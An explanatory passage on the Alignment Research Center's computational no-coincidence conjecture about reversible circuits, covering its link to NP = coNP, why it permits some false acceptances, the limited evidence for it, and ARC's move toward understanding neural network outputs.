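If the 99% were replaced by a requirement that V reject every circuit without property P, this would be as strong as NP = coNP. For any formula F, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves everything unchanged if x satisfies F, and otherwise flips every bit of z. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when x satisfies F, so the circuit has property P exactly when F is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of unsatisfiability, namely the advice that makes V accept its circuit.

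The conjecture is weaker because it allows V to accept some circuits that lack the property. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2^n different endings matter, each with a 2^(−n) chance of violating the property, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits have the property for no reason beyond the unchanged bits, so V has to accept them on that basis. The same advice may then make V accept the other 63%, which lack the property.

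V would give an approver good evidence only about circuits that nobody chose with V in mind, because a producer that knew V could search for flawed circuits that V accepts.

The evidence for the conjecture is mostly intuition, plus a few small experiments. ARC's Eric Neyman reports that small circuits generated to have the property had very obvious structure that explained it. Larger circuits could have subtler reasons, or none that fit in a short piece of advice. His colleague Jacob Hilton says ARC would give up this version if random circuits had the property fairly often, because the property would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones, so the exact figure of 99% may not matter much.

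The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. The UK AI Security Institute still lists proving it as an open problem. ARC's work has moved toward a more practical goal. *Competing with sampling* describes that goal as understanding a neural network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs.
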